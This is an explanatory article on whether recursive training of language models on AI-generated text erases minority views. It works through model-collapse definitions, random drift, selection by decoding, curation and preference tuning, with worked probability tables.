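# Does recursive training on AI-generated text erase minority views?

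## The claim and the terms it needs

A large language model is a computer program that extracts statistical patterns from a very large body of text, called a corpus, and uses them to write new text. People wrote nearly all of the text used to train the early models. Since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, text written by these models has spread across the web, where developers collect much of their training data.

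Recursive training means repeatedly training models on text that includes the output of earlier models. In each round, called a generation, developers train a model, the model writes text, and that text helps to train the next model. In experiments, researchers have seen models lose quality or variety over generations, an effect they call model collapse. Those experiments led to the further claim that recursive training will erase minority views, meaning positions on a contested question that appear in only a small share of the relevant documents.

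### How a model turns text into probabilities and back

A language model assigns a probability to each word that could come next in a text. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) uses the example of "So long and thanks for", after which the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The program writes by sampling, which means picking the next word at random according to these probabilities. It would pick "all" about 44 times in 100 and "that" about 8 times. It then adds the chosen word to the text, computes new probabilities and samples again. After "all", for example, "the" has a probability of 0.77. In practice, the units are tokens, which are words or parts of words.

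The probabilities come from pretraining. The model predicts each next token in the corpus, and training adjusts its parameters, the numbers inside its network, to make the actual next token more probable. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on over 15 trillion tokens.

This procedure gives a model tendencies rather than a stored list of opinions. If 3% of the documents on some question take one side, a perfectly trained model takes that side in about 3% of the texts it writes on the question. The tendency also depends on the prompt, the text a user supplies, because the model computes its probabilities from everything that comes before the next token. For example, a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species* makes "Charles" likely, and a request for objections to a policy makes objections likely.

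The tail of a distribution is its rare items. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, informally describe it as real data with low probability. In a text corpus, the tail includes unusual words, obscure names and low-frequency evidence, which is facts, cases or observations that only a few documents record. Because any batch of generated text is finite, it can omit a rare item even if the model gives that item the correct small probability.

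Model output gets back into training data in several ways. People post chatbot text online and developers scrape it, according to the computing magazine Communications of the ACM. Scientific American's *AI-Generated Data Can Poison Future AI Models* (2023) points to news sites that publish AI-written articles and to paid annotation. When researchers in Lausanne asked workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to summarize medical abstracts, about a third of the 46 summaries showed signs of ChatGPT use. Developers also train on model output deliberately. Axios' *This is AI's brain on AI* (2024) lists Meta, Google and Anthropic among the companies that do. Yarin Gal, a machine-learning researcher at Oxford, told Communications of the ACM that users filter the chatbot text they post and tend to leave out what is false or senseless.

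### The claim in four links

The claim about minority views is a chain, and it needs every one of these links to hold:

1. Rare items vanish first when models train on the output of other models.
2. Minority positions behave like rare items.
3. Real training resembles the loop that researchers have studied.
4. The loss cannot be undone from inside the corpus: no filtering, reweighting or retraining on the remaining text brings the content back.

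Rare items could vanish through drift or selection. Drift is random change in how common an item is, caused by copying a finite sample, and it is mainly a risk to items that occur only a few times. Selection is any systematic tendency of models, filters or people to pass on some content more often than the rest, and it can make any item rarer, however common it is.

Minority positions differ from rare items such as words, though most statements of the claim take the step from one to the other for granted. A rare word is a fixed string, while a position has no fixed wording and is usually expressed in common words. A position can also be in the minority without being rare. If 100,000 documents discuss a question and 2% of them take the unpopular side, that side has 2,000 documents. That is far too many for one unlucky sample of similar size to miss, and only steady selection against the position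 could remove it within a few generations. A position that appears in three documents is much closer to a rare word in this respect.

Whether real training resembles the studied loop depends largely on what happens to older text. Under replacement, each generation's synthetic text (text that a model wrote) replaces the earlier corpus, while under accumulation, developers add it to the existing corpus. Sanmi Koyejo, a Stanford computer scientist and co-author of the paper by Schaeffer and colleagues, told Communications of the ACM that developers accumulate text in practice and that this slows the degradation.

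The claim is only that the loss is permanent "from inside the corpus". Gal writes more bluntly that items a model fails to sample "will never appear again". This holds in a closed loop, where each model sees only what the previous one wrote. Archives of older writing and fresh human text (newly collected human writing) come from outside the loop, so they could repair the loss.

### What could be lost, and in what sense

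Discussions of the claim tend to mix up positions, arguments and evidence. Suppose the residents of a valley disagree about building a dam, and most documents favor it while a few oppose it. "Do not build" is a position. "Silt would fill the reservoir within thirty years" is an argument for that position. A survey that measured the silt in a neighboring river, and that survives in two old reports, is evidence.

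The position is easy to recover, since anyone who can state a proposal can state its rejection. The argument takes some reasoning, and a capable model might work it out again from general knowledge about rivers. But reasoning can't reproduce the surveyors' figure once both reports are gone. A corpus could therefore keep the opposition to the dam but lose the grounds for it, making the opponents look merely stubborn.

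"Lost" is also ambiguous. A position may be absent from the corpus, meaning that no document states it. It may be absent from a model's usual answers, as when someone asks a neutral question about the dam a hundred times and the model recommends building it every time. Or it may be unobtainable, so that even a direct request for the case against the dam produces nothing the dam's opponents would recognize.

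Prompts change the probabilities of a model's outputs, so a model whose usual answers never mention the opposition may still write a good case for it on request. A model may also compose an argument that no document in its corpus contains. Coverage, the share of a reference set of items that still appears, measures absence from a corpus or from a sample of output, but it doesn't measure what a model could produce if asked.

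What a model leaves out of its usual answers still matters for the loop, because the text people post online depends heavily on what they thought to ask for, and someone who has never heard of the silt survey will not ask for it.

### From vanishing tails to vanishing views

The claim goes back to *The Curse of Recursion*, a May 2023 preprint by Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues. They first called the effect "model dementia", but dropped the phrase after feedback that it trivialized the medical condition and could cause offence. Its replacement, "model collapse", alludes to mode collapse, a failure in which an image generator settles on a limited set of outputs. In the preprint's abstract, they wrote that using model output in training causes "irreversible defects" in which the tails of the original distribution disappear. In the *Nature* version of July 2024, *AI models collapse when trained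 on recursively generated data*, they narrowed the cause to "indiscriminate use" of that output.

"AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data" (*Nature*, 2024) defines model collapse as a degenerative process in which the output of one generation of models pollutes the training set of the next, which then "mis-perceives" reality. In early model collapse, the model begins to lose information about the tails of the distribution. In late model collapse, it converges to a distribution that bears little resemblance to the original, often with much less variance. The preprint also included the entangling of modes, the separate peaks of a distribution, in late collapse, but the *Nature* definition omits this.

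Early collapse is the stage relevant to minority views, because a model that has lost only the tails of its distribution can still write fluently. A later survey, *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), describes early collapse as the model improving on common cases and getting worse on rare ones.

Shumailov and colleagues make the link to social minorities in a single remark in their discussion section. They argue that fairness requires models to keep representing low-probability events, because "such events are often relevant to marginalized groups". They cite no study for this claim, which was already in the preprint, and none of the experiments in the main text measures opinions or compares social groups. Their language-model tests use Wikipedia text and measure perplexity, which is how improbable a text is under a model.

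Ilia Shumailov, the *Nature* paper's first author, told Scientific American in 2023 that models would clearly become more biased without explicit effort. A year later he told Axios that "minority data" would bear most of the problems. Axios also reported that he and other researchers had tracked shifts in data over generations of models trained on synthetic data, and had found that these could lead to a loss of fairness even in datasets that started out unbiased. Popular Science's *AI trained on AI churns out gibberish garbage* described a possible "whittling down of minority views or expression". This extended the concern from marginalized groups to minority views, which the main experiments in the *Nature* paper had not tested.

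Claims about minority groups and claims about minority views need separate evidence, because a small community may share the majority opinion on most questions and an unpopular opinion may have supporters in every community. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) reports that recursive training widened demographic disparities even as perplexity improved. That finding concerns groups, so it supports the claim about opinions only indirectly. Koyejo told Communications of the ACM that less represented demographics could be erased but that no one had studied this well. His Stanford colleague Diyi Yang added that there had been very little research on collapse and diversity, partly because developers do not disclose how they train their largest models.

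Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026) make the claim most explicitly in *Position: the Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine*. They argue that collapse produces models that favor dominant viewpoints more with each generation and removes under-represented viewpoints from the data. They treat marginalized viewpoints, dialects and small languages alike as content already in the tail of the data distribution. However, they measured only languages. They computed the perplexity GPT-2 assigns to sentences in several languages, and found that the distributions shifted and began to overlap after they added generated samples. They call this result preliminary, and concede that most experiments so far rely on theoretical models, tightly controlled datasets or well-resourced settings.

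### The dispute over what "model collapse" means

Schaeffer and colleagues annotated 28 papers on model collapse by hand and found that they used eight definitions, often without explicitly stating which. Several of these definitions rely on population risk, the expected error over all real data. Tail risk, the expected error on rare data alone, can get worse while population risk does not change. The table lists the eight definitions and applies each to the disappearance of a rare view.

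| Definition | What has to happen | Does the loss of a rare view count? |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic rise in population risk | Average error jumps | No; a rare view hardly moves an average |
| Any rise in population risk | Average error ends above its level with real data alone | Only through a minute rise |
| Diverging population risk | Average error grows without limit over the generations | No |
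| Collapsing variance | Output shrinks toward a single point | Only as part of a general loss of variety |
| Change in scaling law | Extra data helps less than it would if it were all real | No |
| Disappearance or entangling of modes | A distinct cluster of real data vanishes or blurs into another | Yes, if the view forms its own cluster |
| Disappearance of tail data | The model stops producing rare cases | Yes |
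| Appearance of hallucinated data | Output includes things outside the real distribution | No |

Whether a result counts as collapse can depend on the definition. One team trained an image generator on its own output, and the error doubled by the fifth generation and then leveled off. That team called this collapse because it counted any rise in error. Another team looked at the same figure and concluded that the model had avoided collapse, because the error had stopped growing.

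Schaeffer and colleagues find that the 2023 preprint also shifts between meanings of collapse. Its definitions concern tails and modes, but one of its central proofs, about bell-shaped distributions, concerns average distance from the original. That distance grows without limit because the estimated mean wanders at random. The tails also shrink, but that isn't what increases the distance. In the preprint's language-model test, perplexity rose and then settled 12.5% to 50% above that of the first model. Schaeffer and colleagues take this to mean that the tails had not collapsed. Shumailov and colleagues had called it collapse, pointing out that later models favored text to which the first model assigned high probability and also wrote some text the first model would never have produced. Average perplexity doesn't separate rare content from the rest, so it can't show which reading is right.

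The critics dismiss much of the popular alarm. They argue that replacement is unrealistic, because nobody deletes the internet after training a model, and that population risk does not diverge under accumulation. But they expect that real tail data will be lost and that subgroups will often bear the harm. Nobody can yet say how much of this data will be lost or how fast. The critics also note that, to their knowledge, no one had connected data accumulation to definitions of model collapse that are not based on population risk. The best-known result in favor of accumulation therefore left open what happens to rare content.

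Jarvis and colleagues admit to mixing definitions themselves, but reply that small communities suffer first whichever definition is adopted. Schaeffer and colleagues had estimated, from a simple sampling model, that developers could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of total collapse. That estimate assumes about a quadrillion tokens of real text, which many languages and communities do not have. The objection is sound for languages with little text. How far it applies to an unpopular opinion in English depends on how many documents state that opinion.

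No agreed definition has followed. *Context Collapse* (2026) reuses the list of eight. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) proposes that collapse occurs when the probability that the model's parameters lie at least some fixed distance from the true ones tends to 1 over generations, even for very large samples. It defines collapse this way because a developer runs one sequence of training rounds and never sees the average over many. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) uses the term "knowledge collapse" for a continuous narrowing of ideas. This definition is the closest to the fear about minority positions, and the paper says recent work theorizes that knowledge collapse will follow from model collapse.

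## How chance removes rare content

Random drift can remove content from a corpus even if no model or person prefers one kind of text to another. To isolate this effect, assume each model learns the exact shares in its training text, nobody filters its output, and this output replaces the whole corpus. Suppose a share p of the documents contains some item, such as a word, a measurement or a stated position. The model writes M new documents independently. Each one lacks the item with probability 1 − p, so all of them lack it with probability (1 − p)^M.

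If the corpus stays the same size and p is small, the probability that an item vanishes in one generation is almost exactly e^(−pM), where e is about 2.718 and pM is the number of old documents that contained the item. The risk therefore depends almost entirely on how many documents contain the item. An item in a single document has about a 37% chance of vanishing, whether the corpus has ten thousand documents or ten billion. For an item in ten documents, the chance is about 0.005%.

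The target of standard training is the exact shares in the training data, though real models don't learn these perfectly. In *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*, Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024) showed this for a simplified language model that predicts the next token from a fixed number of preceding tokens. The usual training objective is optimized when the model's probabilities match the observed frequencies.

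### Why the losses last

The number of new documents that contain the item follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in M tosses of a biased coin. The average number is pM, so the item's expected share in the next generation is still p. The variance of that share is p(1 − p)/M. An item in 10,000 of a million documents will appear in about 10,000 of the next million, give or take 100. An item in only one of the million has a 37% chance of no copies in the next generation, a 37% chance of one and a 26% chance of two or more.

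The share has no tendency to return to its starting value, because the next model is trained only on text with the new share. If the count falls from 10,000 to 9,900, the next count will vary around 9,900. If it reaches zero, it stays there, because a model that gives no probability to unseen items will never write the item again. Mathematicians call this an absorbing state, meaning one that a process can enter but can't leave. The other absorbing state is when every document contains the item.

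The process must end with the item in every document or in none. If the item starts at share q and has probability f of ending up in every document, its average final share is f, because the final share is either 1 or 0. The average share never changes, so f equals q, and the item eventually disappears with probability 1 − q. Shumailov and colleagues give this result in the *Nature* paper for models whose only errors come from sampling. They conclude that recursive training on such data must end with every sample identical.

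This probability covers an unlimited number of generations, so it is a poor guide to which items are in danger. An opinion in 60% of documents would eventually vanish in 40% of runs, even though it is not rare. The chance of loss in the next generation, (1 − q)^M, distinguishes rare items from common ones.

### The same process in population genetics

Geneticists have studied this process since the 1930s as the Wright–Fisher model. In that model, a population has a fixed number of gene copies, and each copy in the new generation inherits from a random copy in the old one. Variants of a gene, called alleles, drift toward loss or fixation, the state in which every copy is the same variant. In a text corpus, documents correspond to gene copies, and the views they express correspond to alleles.

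Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, proves the correspondence for a unigram model, which writes each word independently according to its overall frequency. In Theorem 1(a), model output replaces a fraction α of the corpus in each generation, and μ is the combined share of any chosen set of minority words. The expected value of μ stays the same, and a new batch of M words contains none of these words with probability (1 − μ)^M. When model output replaces the whole corpus (α = 1), the recursion is exactly the Wright–Fisher process.

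Replacing only part of the corpus in each generation slows drift but doesn't change the eventual outcome. In the appendix, Riis shows that a word with k copies among M eventually disappears with probability 1 − k/M for any replaced share α above zero. If the model rewrites a random quarter of the corpus in each generation, drift slows by a factor of about 2.3 rather than 4, because randomly choosing which old text to discard adds randomness. A word with a single copy then has a probability of about 19% of vanishing in one generation, compared with 37% under full replacement.

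The theorem is about words, but the same arithmetic applies to positions if each document takes its side independently of the others. The analogy to genetic drift predates language models. A 2012 paper, *Structural Drift*, applies it to learning in sequence, where each learner's data come from the previous learner. Measurements give some support to the theory's predictions about rare words. In *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, Le (2026) found that drift accounts for the losses in simple word-count models, but not in a pretrained neural network.

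### How fast items disappear

The chance of losing an item over several generations can be calculated from the chance over one. Each copy of an item starts its own line of descent, and in a large corpus the lines of a rare item hardly affect one another. A line dies out in the first generation with a probability of 0.37, so an item with three copies is lost in that generation with a probability of 0.37³, or about 5%. The probability that a line dies out within k + 1 generations is e^(−s), where s is the probability that it survives k generations. This gives 37% after one generation, 53% after two and 84% after ten.

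Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally turned this reasoning into bounds in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024). They proved that an item with c copies in the original corpus has a probability of at least 1 − e^(−c/k) of surviving k generations of full replacement, so the time to forget a word is roughly proportional to the number of times it occurred. Their formal analysis covers unigram models. The bounds on how many distinct words remain also held closely when they recursively trained models that take preceding words into account on Wikitext-2, a collection of Wikipedia text, with a million tokens written per generation.

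Seddik and colleagues studied what they call total collapse, when only one possible next token remains after a given context. They proved that it is certain under full replacement. The expected time is between roughly n and n² generations, where n is the number of training examples for that context, and their simulations suggest a time near n. Any one rare item disappears far sooner than total collapse, so a figure for one doesn't apply to the other.

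A similar result holds for bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions. Each generation estimates the mean and variance from the previous generation's samples, then draws new samples from the fitted curve. The variance estimates are right on average, but their errors multiply, so a 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves 99% of the starting value. Shumailov and colleagues proved that the variance goes to zero with probability 1, which means the samples converge to a single point. According to Suresh and colleagues, this takes roughly n generations, where n is now the number of samples in each generation.

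### A corpus of one million documents

Suppose a million documents discuss a contested question, and a model's output replaces all of them in each generation. The table gives the probability that an item has disappeared after 1, 10 and 100 generations.

| Documents that contain the item at the start | After 1 generation | After 10 generations | After 100 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 84% | 98% |
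| 3 | 5% | 60% | 94% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 18% | 82% |
| 100 | practically 0 | practically 0 | 14% |
| 10,000 (1% of the corpus) | practically 0 | practically 0 | practically 0 |

The last row describes a minority position expressed in 1% of the documents. Its chance of vanishing in one generation is 0.99 to the millionth power, a decimal with more than 4,000 zeros before the first nonzero digit. Its chance of surviving 1,000 generations is still above 99.99%, according to the bound of Suresh and colleagues.

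In population genetics, the mean number of generations until a variant's loss or fixation is −2M[p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)], where M is the number of copies, p is the variant's starting share, and ln is the natural logarithm. *Allelic Entropy and Times until Loss or Fixation of Neutral Polymorphisms* (Ferretti and Ribeca, 2023) derives this classic formula from the rate at which a population loses entropy, a measure of its variety. With M at one million and p at 0.01, the mean time is about 112,000 generations, or more than 9,000 years at one generation a month.

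For a single document, the same formula gives an average of about 30 generations. Most such items disappear within ten generations, but a few last much longer and raise the average. The formula is an approximation that works best for large populations, but no plausible correction would bring the two cases close together.

A position can keep its share while losing much of the evidence that supports it. Suppose that each of the 10,000 dissenting documents reports one observation found nowhere else. After ten generations, the position's share would still be close to 1%, with a typical deviation of 0.03 percentage points, but about five in six of the original observations would have disappeared. In the dam example, the silt survey appears in two reports and would have about a 14% chance of disappearing in the first generation.

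Rare phrasing is also at risk, because a phrase can't be more common than its rarest word and is usually much less common. Riis points out that the longer context that allowed a model to reproduce a phrase often disappears first, while the words themselves survive. The word-count models in that study then fall back on shorter contexts, which keeps the text fluent but makes it more generic. A distinctive way of stating an unpopular position could therefore disappear while plainer statements of it remain.

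The absorbing state also affects these items differently. Neural networks rarely give any string of words a probability of exactly zero, so an absent item can return. Suppose a model whose training text contains no opposition to the dam still argues against it in one document out of 100,000. It would produce about ten such documents per generation in the example, so the position would keep reappearing. The surveyors' exact figure, however, would return only by coincidence, and nothing would identify it as correct.

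### Correlated documents and growing corpora

The example assumes a million independent draws, and Riis likewise treats a corpus as many independent documents. Documents in real synthetic text are often not independent. A company may produce thousands of articles from one prompt template, or hundreds of pages may repeat the same chatbot answer. If new documents come in groups of c, and all the documents in a group take the same side, M documents amount to only M/c independent draws, which is the effective M. When the documents in a group agree only partly, with a correlation of r, the variance of the share rises by a factor of 1 + (c − 1)r and the effective M falls by the same factor.

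The next table keeps the million documents and the 1% position but lowers the effective M.

| Effective M | Size of fully uniform groups | Chance that the 1% position vanishes in one generation | Mean time to loss or fixation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 1 | practically 0 | about 112,000 generations |
| 10,000 | 100 | practically 0 | about 1,120 generations |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.004% | about 112 generations |
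| 100 | 10,000 | 37% | about 11 generations |

Correlation can therefore shorten the waiting time greatly. But the position becomes as easy to lose as a measurement reported in a single document only when a million documents amount to about 100 independent draws. That could happen if a developer builds a synthetic dataset from a hundred prompts and each prompt determines which side the text takes. It seems very unlikely for text that millions of people request in their own words.

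Minority views on obscure questions are more likely to disappear by chance. If only 1,000 documents discuss a local dispute, a position taken in 1% of them appears in ten, and the relevant M is about 1,000 no matter how large the whole corpus is. Seddik and colleagues similarly argue that when a corpus contains very many contexts, each has few examples, and variety within any one context can disappear quickly.

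Documents written by the same model are also correlated because they share that model's errors, and writing more text doesn't average those errors out. Suppose imperfect training randomly shifts how often the model takes the 1% position, typically by 0.1 percentage points up or down. That is ten times the sampling error for a million documents, so the effective M is about 10,000 even if the model writes a billion documents. Combining text from several independently trained models would partly cancel such errors, but models that share training data may share errors too.

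Growth counteracts this loss. Ferretti and Ribeca prove that in an exponentially growing population, variants have a nonzero probability of coexisting forever, because later generations add less and less random change. If each generation's corpus were twice as large as the last, the sampling variance of all future generations together would equal that of a single generation at the starting size. The share of the 1% position would then barely change. Ferretti and Ribeca warn that unlimited growth is unrealistic over long periods.

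They also note that in a large population even a slight advantage or disadvantage matters more in the long run. In the example, chance moves the 1% position by about 100 documents per generation, in either direction. A model that took the position in 0.98% of its documents after training on text with 1% would produce about 200 fewer such documents in one generation. This kind of bias, which Riis analyzes separately as selection, pushes the same way every generation.

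## How selection shrinks a minority position

The retention factor, s, is a position's share of model output divided by its share of the training text. If a position appears in 1% of training documents and 0.98% of the model's documents, s is 0.98. If a filter or a person selects which output enters the next corpus, s is calculated from the selected output only. The share tends to shrink in every generation when s is below 1, and changes only through drift when s is 1.

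Under replacement, the factors multiply across generations. With a constant s, a position that starts at share p has an expected share of p × s^t after t generations. If s = 0.5, a position in 10,000 of a million documents is expected to fall to 5,000, then 2,500, and below one after 14 generations. Drift alone would take thousands of times longer, on average, to eliminate the position.

| Retention factor | Generations until the share halves | Generations until 10,000 documents fall below one |
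|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 34 | 456 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 88 |
| 0.8 | 3 | 42 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 14 |

A larger corpus protects a position from drift but hardly from selection. In a billion documents, the 1% position would start with 10 million, and s = 0.5 would still bring it below one document after 24 generations. The factors for successive stages of the loop also multiply. If decoding, filtering and publishing each have a factor of 0.9, their combined factor is 0.73.

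### Decoding

Decoding turns a model's probabilities into text. Plain sampling gives every position s = 1 on average if the model has learned the right shares. Many systems have a temperature setting, T, which raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. At T = 1 nothing changes. Below 1, likely options become likelier, and as T approaches 0 the model always picks the likeliest one.

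Suppose 90% of documents take one position and 10% take the other, and that a model chooses between them in a single draw. Sampling at a temperature of 0.8 raises the 9-to-1 odds to the power of 1/0.8, or 1.25, which makes them about 15.6 to 1 and cuts the minority's share to 6.0%. The next model learns that share, and sampling at the same temperature reduces it again.

| Generation | Minority share | Retention factor in that generation |
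|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | |
| 1 | 6.0% | 0.60 |
| 2 | 3.1% | 0.52 |
| 3 | 1.35% | 0.43 |
| 4 | 0.47% | 0.35 |
| 5 | 0.12% | 0.26 |

The retention factor falls as the position gets rarer, so the minority share shrinks faster than s^t with a constant s. In a corpus of a million documents, the minority would go from 100,000 documents to about 1,200 after five generations and to less than one after nine.

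This is an idealization, because in practice temperature acts on tokens, and a position can be worded in many ways. Suppose the first token settles which side a text takes. If the majority uses 30 openings at 3% probability each and the minority uses one at 10%, a temperature of 0.8 raises the minority's share to about 13%. If the majority instead uses one opening at 90% and the minority uses ten at 1% each, the minority's share falls to about 3.5%. Low temperature favors stock phrases, so it favors the majority only to the extent that the majority relies on them more.

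Two other common methods cut off unlikely text altogether. Nucleus sampling samples only from the smallest set of likeliest tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold such as 0.9. Suppose a single token decides between two positions. With this threshold, a split of 91% and 9% would lose the minority position at once, but a split of 89% and 11% would stay unchanged. Beam search tracks several of the most probable partial texts and outputs the most probable complete text it finds. Like a temperature near zero, it can give a minority position a retention factor of 0. Riis shows that if models always choose the likeliest next word, two patterns that share a context but continue differently cannot both survive.

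*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) uses an example about image labels to explain why sampling is safer. A dataset contains pictures of female health workers who could be either doctors or nurses, and two-thirds of the labels say "nurse". A classifier that always gives the likeliest label calls all of them nurses, and the error carries over into the next dataset. A model that samples labels in the proportions it learned keeps the share of "nurse" labels at two-thirds.

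Suppose that in each round people add m new examples and the model labels k more, while all the earlier data stay. Let δ be the largest gap between the bias of a model's outputs and the bias of its training data. If δ does not grow as the dataset grows, the bias of the outputs never differs from that of the original human data by more than δ × (m + k)/m. When the model supplies 80% of the new examples, (m + k)/m is 5, so a δ of 1 percentage point limits the total difference to 5 points.

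The bound gives much less assurance for small shares than for large ones. For a position at 1%, an error of 0.02 points corresponds to s = 0.98, and the bound guarantees that the position keeps at least 0.9% of the output. With an error of 0.2 points, the bound allows a total shift of 1 point, which could eliminate the position. The proof also assumes that the distribution of inputs to the model stays the same, so it doesn't cover cases where people stop asking about a subject.

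Their experimental results changed in the direction the theory predicts. In a task on labeling people in photographs, the first model predicted "female" 90% of the time for activities in which about 70% of the labels were female. This rose to 97% after 16 rounds in which models supplied 80% of the new labels. They also fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, for 13 rounds on sentence completions. The average number of quotation marks per completion, a sign of repetitive text, rose from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search but only from 0.4 to 0.6 with nucleus sampling.

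Toxic text made up 23% of the same dataset but about 14.5% of the first model's completions under either method, a retention factor of about 0.63. Over the following rounds, its share stayed at about 14.5% with nucleus sampling and fell to 11.5% with beam search.

### Choosing among outputs

People usually publish only some of what a model writes for them. Midjourney, an image generator, offers four pictures for each request, and users pick one to enlarge. The public dataset JourneyDB collects the enlarged pictures, so users' choices determine what later models can learn from it.

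*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyzes this process mathematically. The model produces K candidates, and a person picks one with probability proportional to e^r, where the reward r measures how much people like an output. If the next model trains only on the chosen outputs and learns them perfectly, each output's new probability is its old probability times a retention factor between 0 and K.

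Suppose people choose a text for the majority position over one for the minority position in 60% of direct comparisons. If the minority position is rare, the texts it competes with almost always take the majority side. Each generation then multiplies the minority position's share by 0.8 if people choose from two candidate texts, by about 0.73 if they choose from four, and by about 0.67 if they choose from very many. Even this mild preference causes rapid loss. With four candidates, a position found in 10,000 of a million documents would fall below one document in about 29 generations.

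Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average reward rises every round until the only outputs left are those with the highest reward the first model could reach. Outputs that people like equally keep their relative shares, but any that people like less than the top ones disappear. An output's initial frequency doesn't affect whether it survives, as long as the first model could produce it.

Automated filters work similarly. Some developers use a reference model to estimate how probable each document is, then discard the improbable ones. Researchers have measured the effect of this filtering mostly on rare words and facts. If such a filter passes half of all documents but only 40% of those that take an unpopular position, then s = 0.8 for that position, even if nobody designed the filter to select for opinions.

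Ferbach and colleagues showed how a seemingly neutral selection criterion can skew content. They used an image generator trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten equally common classes such as cats and ships. In each round they generated 50,000 images and kept 2,500, favoring those that a separate classifier labeled with high confidence. The criterion was not based on any particular class, but the classifier was more confident about some classes than others, and the class shares grew more unequal over the rounds. When real images made up two-thirds of the training mix, the shares stayed roughly equal.

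### Publication that rewards quality

A filter's criteria also affect whether complex text survives. Riis's Theorem 2 concerns models that predict each word from a short window of preceding words. Some of these models also look several words ahead before publishing. Under what Riis calls descriptive publication, the models apply no standard of quality, and their text mirrors existing statistical patterns. Any stable corpus then lacks patterns longer than the short window can reproduce, and looking ahead doesn't help. Under normative publication, the models score or check their text before publishing it, for example for correctness or novelty, and a stable corpus can retain longer patterns.

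Riis tested this with an artificial vocabulary of five tokens and a window of three. Riis measured the gap, in bits, between the actual corpus and the text that a three-token model fitted to it would produce. After 40 generations, the gap was practically zero under descriptive publication and 2.57 bits under normative publication, out of a possible 4.64.

In the normative run, however, the models that looked ahead published from a fixed target that Riis drew at random, independently of the starting corpus. The run therefore preserved the structure that the publication rule rewarded, not the corpus's original structure. The theorem also concerns the length of patterns, not viewpoints. A long, careful argument for an unpopular position could benefit from a filter that checks validity. But Riis cautions that selection in open-ended prose may reinforce patterns that social or editorial preferences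 already favor.

### Preference tuning

Developers also build people's preferences into the language model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a reward model to predict which answer people will prefer. They then adjust the language model to earn a higher reward, with a penalty for moving too far from a reference model, which is usually the language model as it was before this step.

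Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) show in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that this procedure can suppress minority preferences even if the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly. If 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% prefer another, the first earns a slightly higher reward, so a model that maximizes reward without any penalty gives that answer every time.

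The penalty prevents this extreme result but introduces another bias. At the standard setting in their analysis, the tuned model's odds between two answers equal the reference model's odds multiplied by the odds in people's preferences. If the reference model splits 50/50, the tuned model matches people's preferences exactly. If the reference model and the people both split 90/10, the odds become 81 to 1 and the minority answer falls to 1.2%, because the same split counts twice, once through the text and once through the raters. Raters may also prefer common arguments. If 90% of people favor an answer that the reference model gives 10% of the time, the tuned model gives it only half the time.

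If each new reference model were trained on the previous tuned model's output, and raters still split 90/10, the majority answer's odds would grow ninefold every generation. The minority answer would fall from 1.2% to 0.14% and then to 0.015%. Ferbach and colleagues found a close connection between this process and human selection among outputs. With very many candidates, t rounds of selection produce the same distribution as one round of RLHF with a penalty weight of 1/t.

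Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case, in which tuning virtually disregards minority preferences, "preference collapse". If the reference model gives an answer no probability, the tuned model gives it none either, whatever people prefer. The researchers looked for the conditions that cause this in the language models Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B by comparing pairs of responses to the same prompts. The reference models often put nearly all the probability on one response, while the reward models' preferences were more evenly spread.

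This evidence concerns individual texts, and many texts can express the same position. A large difference in probability between two responses doesn't show that the model no longer expresses a view. Xiao and colleagues suspect that length explains much of the imbalance, because the probability of a response shrinks with every token. A short and a long response can therefore have very different probabilities even if both take the same side.

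One proposed fix replaces the penalty with a term that rewards variety, which in theory makes the tuned model match people's preferences exactly. The direct version made OPT-1.3B write unnatural text, with a perplexity above 2,300 compared with about 7 for standard tuning. A modified version applies the new term only to responses to which the reference model gives a reasonably high probability. It reduced the mismatch with the reward model's preferences by 29% for Llama-2-7B and 41% for OPT-1.3B.

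### Conformist copying

Reward-based selection depends on a position's content, but selection can also depend on how common the position is. Researchers in cultural evolution, the study of how customs and beliefs spread, call this second kind conformist copying: adopting the most common behavior more often than its share alone would predict. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson analyze it in *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985), which Riis cites.

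If everyone copies one randomly chosen person, a view held by 10% of people keeps an expected share of 10%, as it does under drift. If everyone instead consults three randomly chosen people and adopts the majority view among them, the minority view's share drops to 2.8%, which is the chance that at least two of the three hold it. The next round reduces it to 0.23%. If half the population consults three people and the other half copies one, the share falls from 10% to 6.4% in one round. These declines happen without anyone disliking the minority view or considering its content.

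A temperature below 1 has the same effect in the two-position example because it increases the larger share. Writers who follow a model's usual answer would add another round of conformist copying before their text enters the next corpus.

Exposure to model output may also change people's tastes. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) extend the analysis of curated loops by letting preferences drift toward whatever the model produces. They prove that if the model and its users both start close enough to one kind of output, that output eventually takes over completely. In their CIFAR-10 experiment, simulated users who initially preferred airplanes raised the airplanes' share from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds. When the users initially preferred cats, the model moved toward cats.

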